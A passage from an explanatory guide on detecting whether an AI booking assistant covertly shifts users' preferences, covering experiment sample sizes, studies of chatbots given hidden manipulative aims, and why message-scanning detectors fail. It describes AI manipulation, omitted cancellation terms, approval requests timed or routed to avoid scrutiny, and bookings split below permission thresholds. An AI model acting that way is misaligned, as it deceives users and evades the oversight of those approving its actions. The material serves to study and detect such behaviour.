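To test whether the agent shifts people's preferences, the builder can randomly assign people to use either the agent or a baseline for several weeks and then compare their tastes. The baseline might be an assistant that picks at random from suitable hotels. The builder should measure tastes through a choice that neither assistant influences directly, such as a separate survey that offers a chain hotel and an independent one at the same price.

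The main difficulty is the number of people. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups, a common approximation for the number needed in each is

16 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where *p* is the share of people who make a given choice. Near 50%, this becomes 4/*d*²:

| Difference to detect | People per group |
| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 100 |
| 10 points | 400 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
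| 1 point | 40,000 |

A test with 200 people would be enough to detect a slanted request that moves approvals by 20 points, but detecting a slow drift that has moved tastes by 1 point would take 80,000 people.

Measuring each person's tastes beforehand reduces the number of people needed. If the earlier and later answers have correlation *r*, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required sample by 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.9, the sample falls from 40,000 people to 7,600. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one instead multiplies the required sample by 2 × (1 − *r*), which increases it when *r* is below one half. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Design* advises that subtraction helps only when the earlier measure strongly predicts the later one.

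Combining several questions into one scale also helps. *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes* (Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon, 2017) recommends using such scales with baseline surveys to make field experiments much cheaper.

In their eight-week test of covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues asked participants about basic income six times before the persuasion began and used a three-question scale at the end. Adjusting for the earlier answers and other background data reduced the standard error from nearly 0.04 standard deviations to 0.018, roughly the same gain as quadrupling the number of participants. On the single yes-or-no measure, the standard error was still 1.36 points, so the test could reliably detect only shifts of about 4 points or more. The estimated effect of 1 point therefore doesn't rule out a true effect of more than 3.

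Asking people about their tastes first might change how they answer later. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found little sign of this and recommended measuring before and after whenever possible. Their conclusion rests on six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly experienced survey-takers, according to a later paper on repeated measure designs in survey experiments.

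Measuring each person more often during the test adds less information than it might seem, because a person's answers are similar from week to week. If eight weekly ratings have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them reduces the variance by about 18%, compared with 88% if they were independent. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2017), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, show that planners who ignore this kind of correlation end up with long studies that are too small. Weekly questions can still show whether the gap between the groups grows. Velez and colleagues asked one every week and found no clear growth.

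Giving each person the agent for one month and the baseline for the next would need fewer people, but any lasting change in taste caused by the agent would carry over into the baseline month and make the two months look alike.

Separate groups are also necessary because people change just by using an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations or to information about the user from a survey, and others had neither. Whichever version people used, their sense of closeness to the chatbot and their view of its competence changed over the five days mostly because of repeated use. Without the group whose chatbot had no information about them, the researchers might have attributed these changes to personalization.

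Averaging across users can also hide steering, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, like those of the simulated left-wing and right-wing users. The builder should decide in advance which change in each user would benefit the agent, and score movement in that direction.

An agent that targets few people, as some of Williams and colleagues' models did, is even harder to catch. If an agent shifted the tastes of 2% of its users by 20 points, the overall average would move by 0.4 points, and detecting that would take 250,000 people per group. Giving the agent the same task with many different user profiles and checking whether its behavior changes takes far fewer resources.

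### Why scanning messages is a weak test

Automatically searching an agent's messages for manipulative tactics would avoid most of this expense. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether the results of such searches correlate with how far people's beliefs move. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as investing, loneliness or privacy. In most conditions the model had a hidden aim, harmful or benign, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the others it had neither. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and their ratings changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction.

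The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from four earlier detection methods. Eight of the nine resulting scores had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the model was, had a correlation of only 0.14.

Random assignment did show an influence, with people whose chatbot had a harmful aim having about twice the odds of moving toward the belief it favored. Although one result concerns the size of a change and the other its direction, a builder who relied on the detectors would have learned little about whom the conversations had affected.

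Asking a language model to predict the change directly worked better, though not well enough to replace people. Four models read each conversation and the person's starting rating, and their predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.38 to 0.46. Their average errors were 14 to 17 points, compared with about 16 for predicting no change for everyone.

Noise in the ratings may partly explain why the correlation is weak, and Shen and colleagues measured beliefs only right after the conversation. People also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Two trained annotators chose the same label for a tactic in 55% of the messages they both read.

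The harmful-manipulation study supports the same conclusion. In conversations about public policy, the chatbot used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when researchers told it to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions in these conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, perhaps because they put people off.

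Manipulation by Dana's assistant is even harder for a scanner to detect. A request that leaves out the cancellation terms contains no suspicious phrase, and a scanner can detect the omission only if it has the actual terms. A request sent at 11 p.m. can have flawless wording. The preference-inferring version may steer her entirely through the hotels it books, without sending a message.

Velez and colleagues are more hopeful about audits, because covert persuasion by a chatbot has to appear in its text. They suggest sending the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more political. Comparing answers this way is a better use of text than counting tactics, and a builder could do the same with bookings by giving two versions of the assistant identical trips to plan. The comparison would show whether the assistant's behavior had changed, but measuring the effect on Dana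 would still take an experiment.

### Signs that a remedy has failed

Once the assistant is in use, full experiments will be occasional, and the builder has to rely on ordinary records between them. Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dana regrets more of her approvals | Some reasonable bookings turn out badly | Show her the full terms before the trip and ask again; compare with approvals from the neutral form |
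| Doubtful requests arrive late in the day or go to her deputy | Those deals appear late, or Dana is away | Randomize the time and the approver |
| Many bookings fall just below the size that needs permission | Her team takes many small trips | Add up the bookings for each event |
| Tastes drift toward whatever is easiest to satisfy | The chain has improved | Compare with people who use the baseline |
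| Ratings dip and then rise above their old level | The assistant was trying things out to learn | See whether the dip also occurs with users it already knows well |
| Users become more predictable | The assistant has come to know them better | Have a separate model predict the choices of both groups |

The dip in ratings deserves particular attention, because the simulated recommender's clicks followed the same pattern.

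An assistant that has barely learned to book trips will show none of these signs, so the builder should test it once it books them about as well as the version without the remedy. The builder should test it again after every update that trains it on new approvals or ratings.
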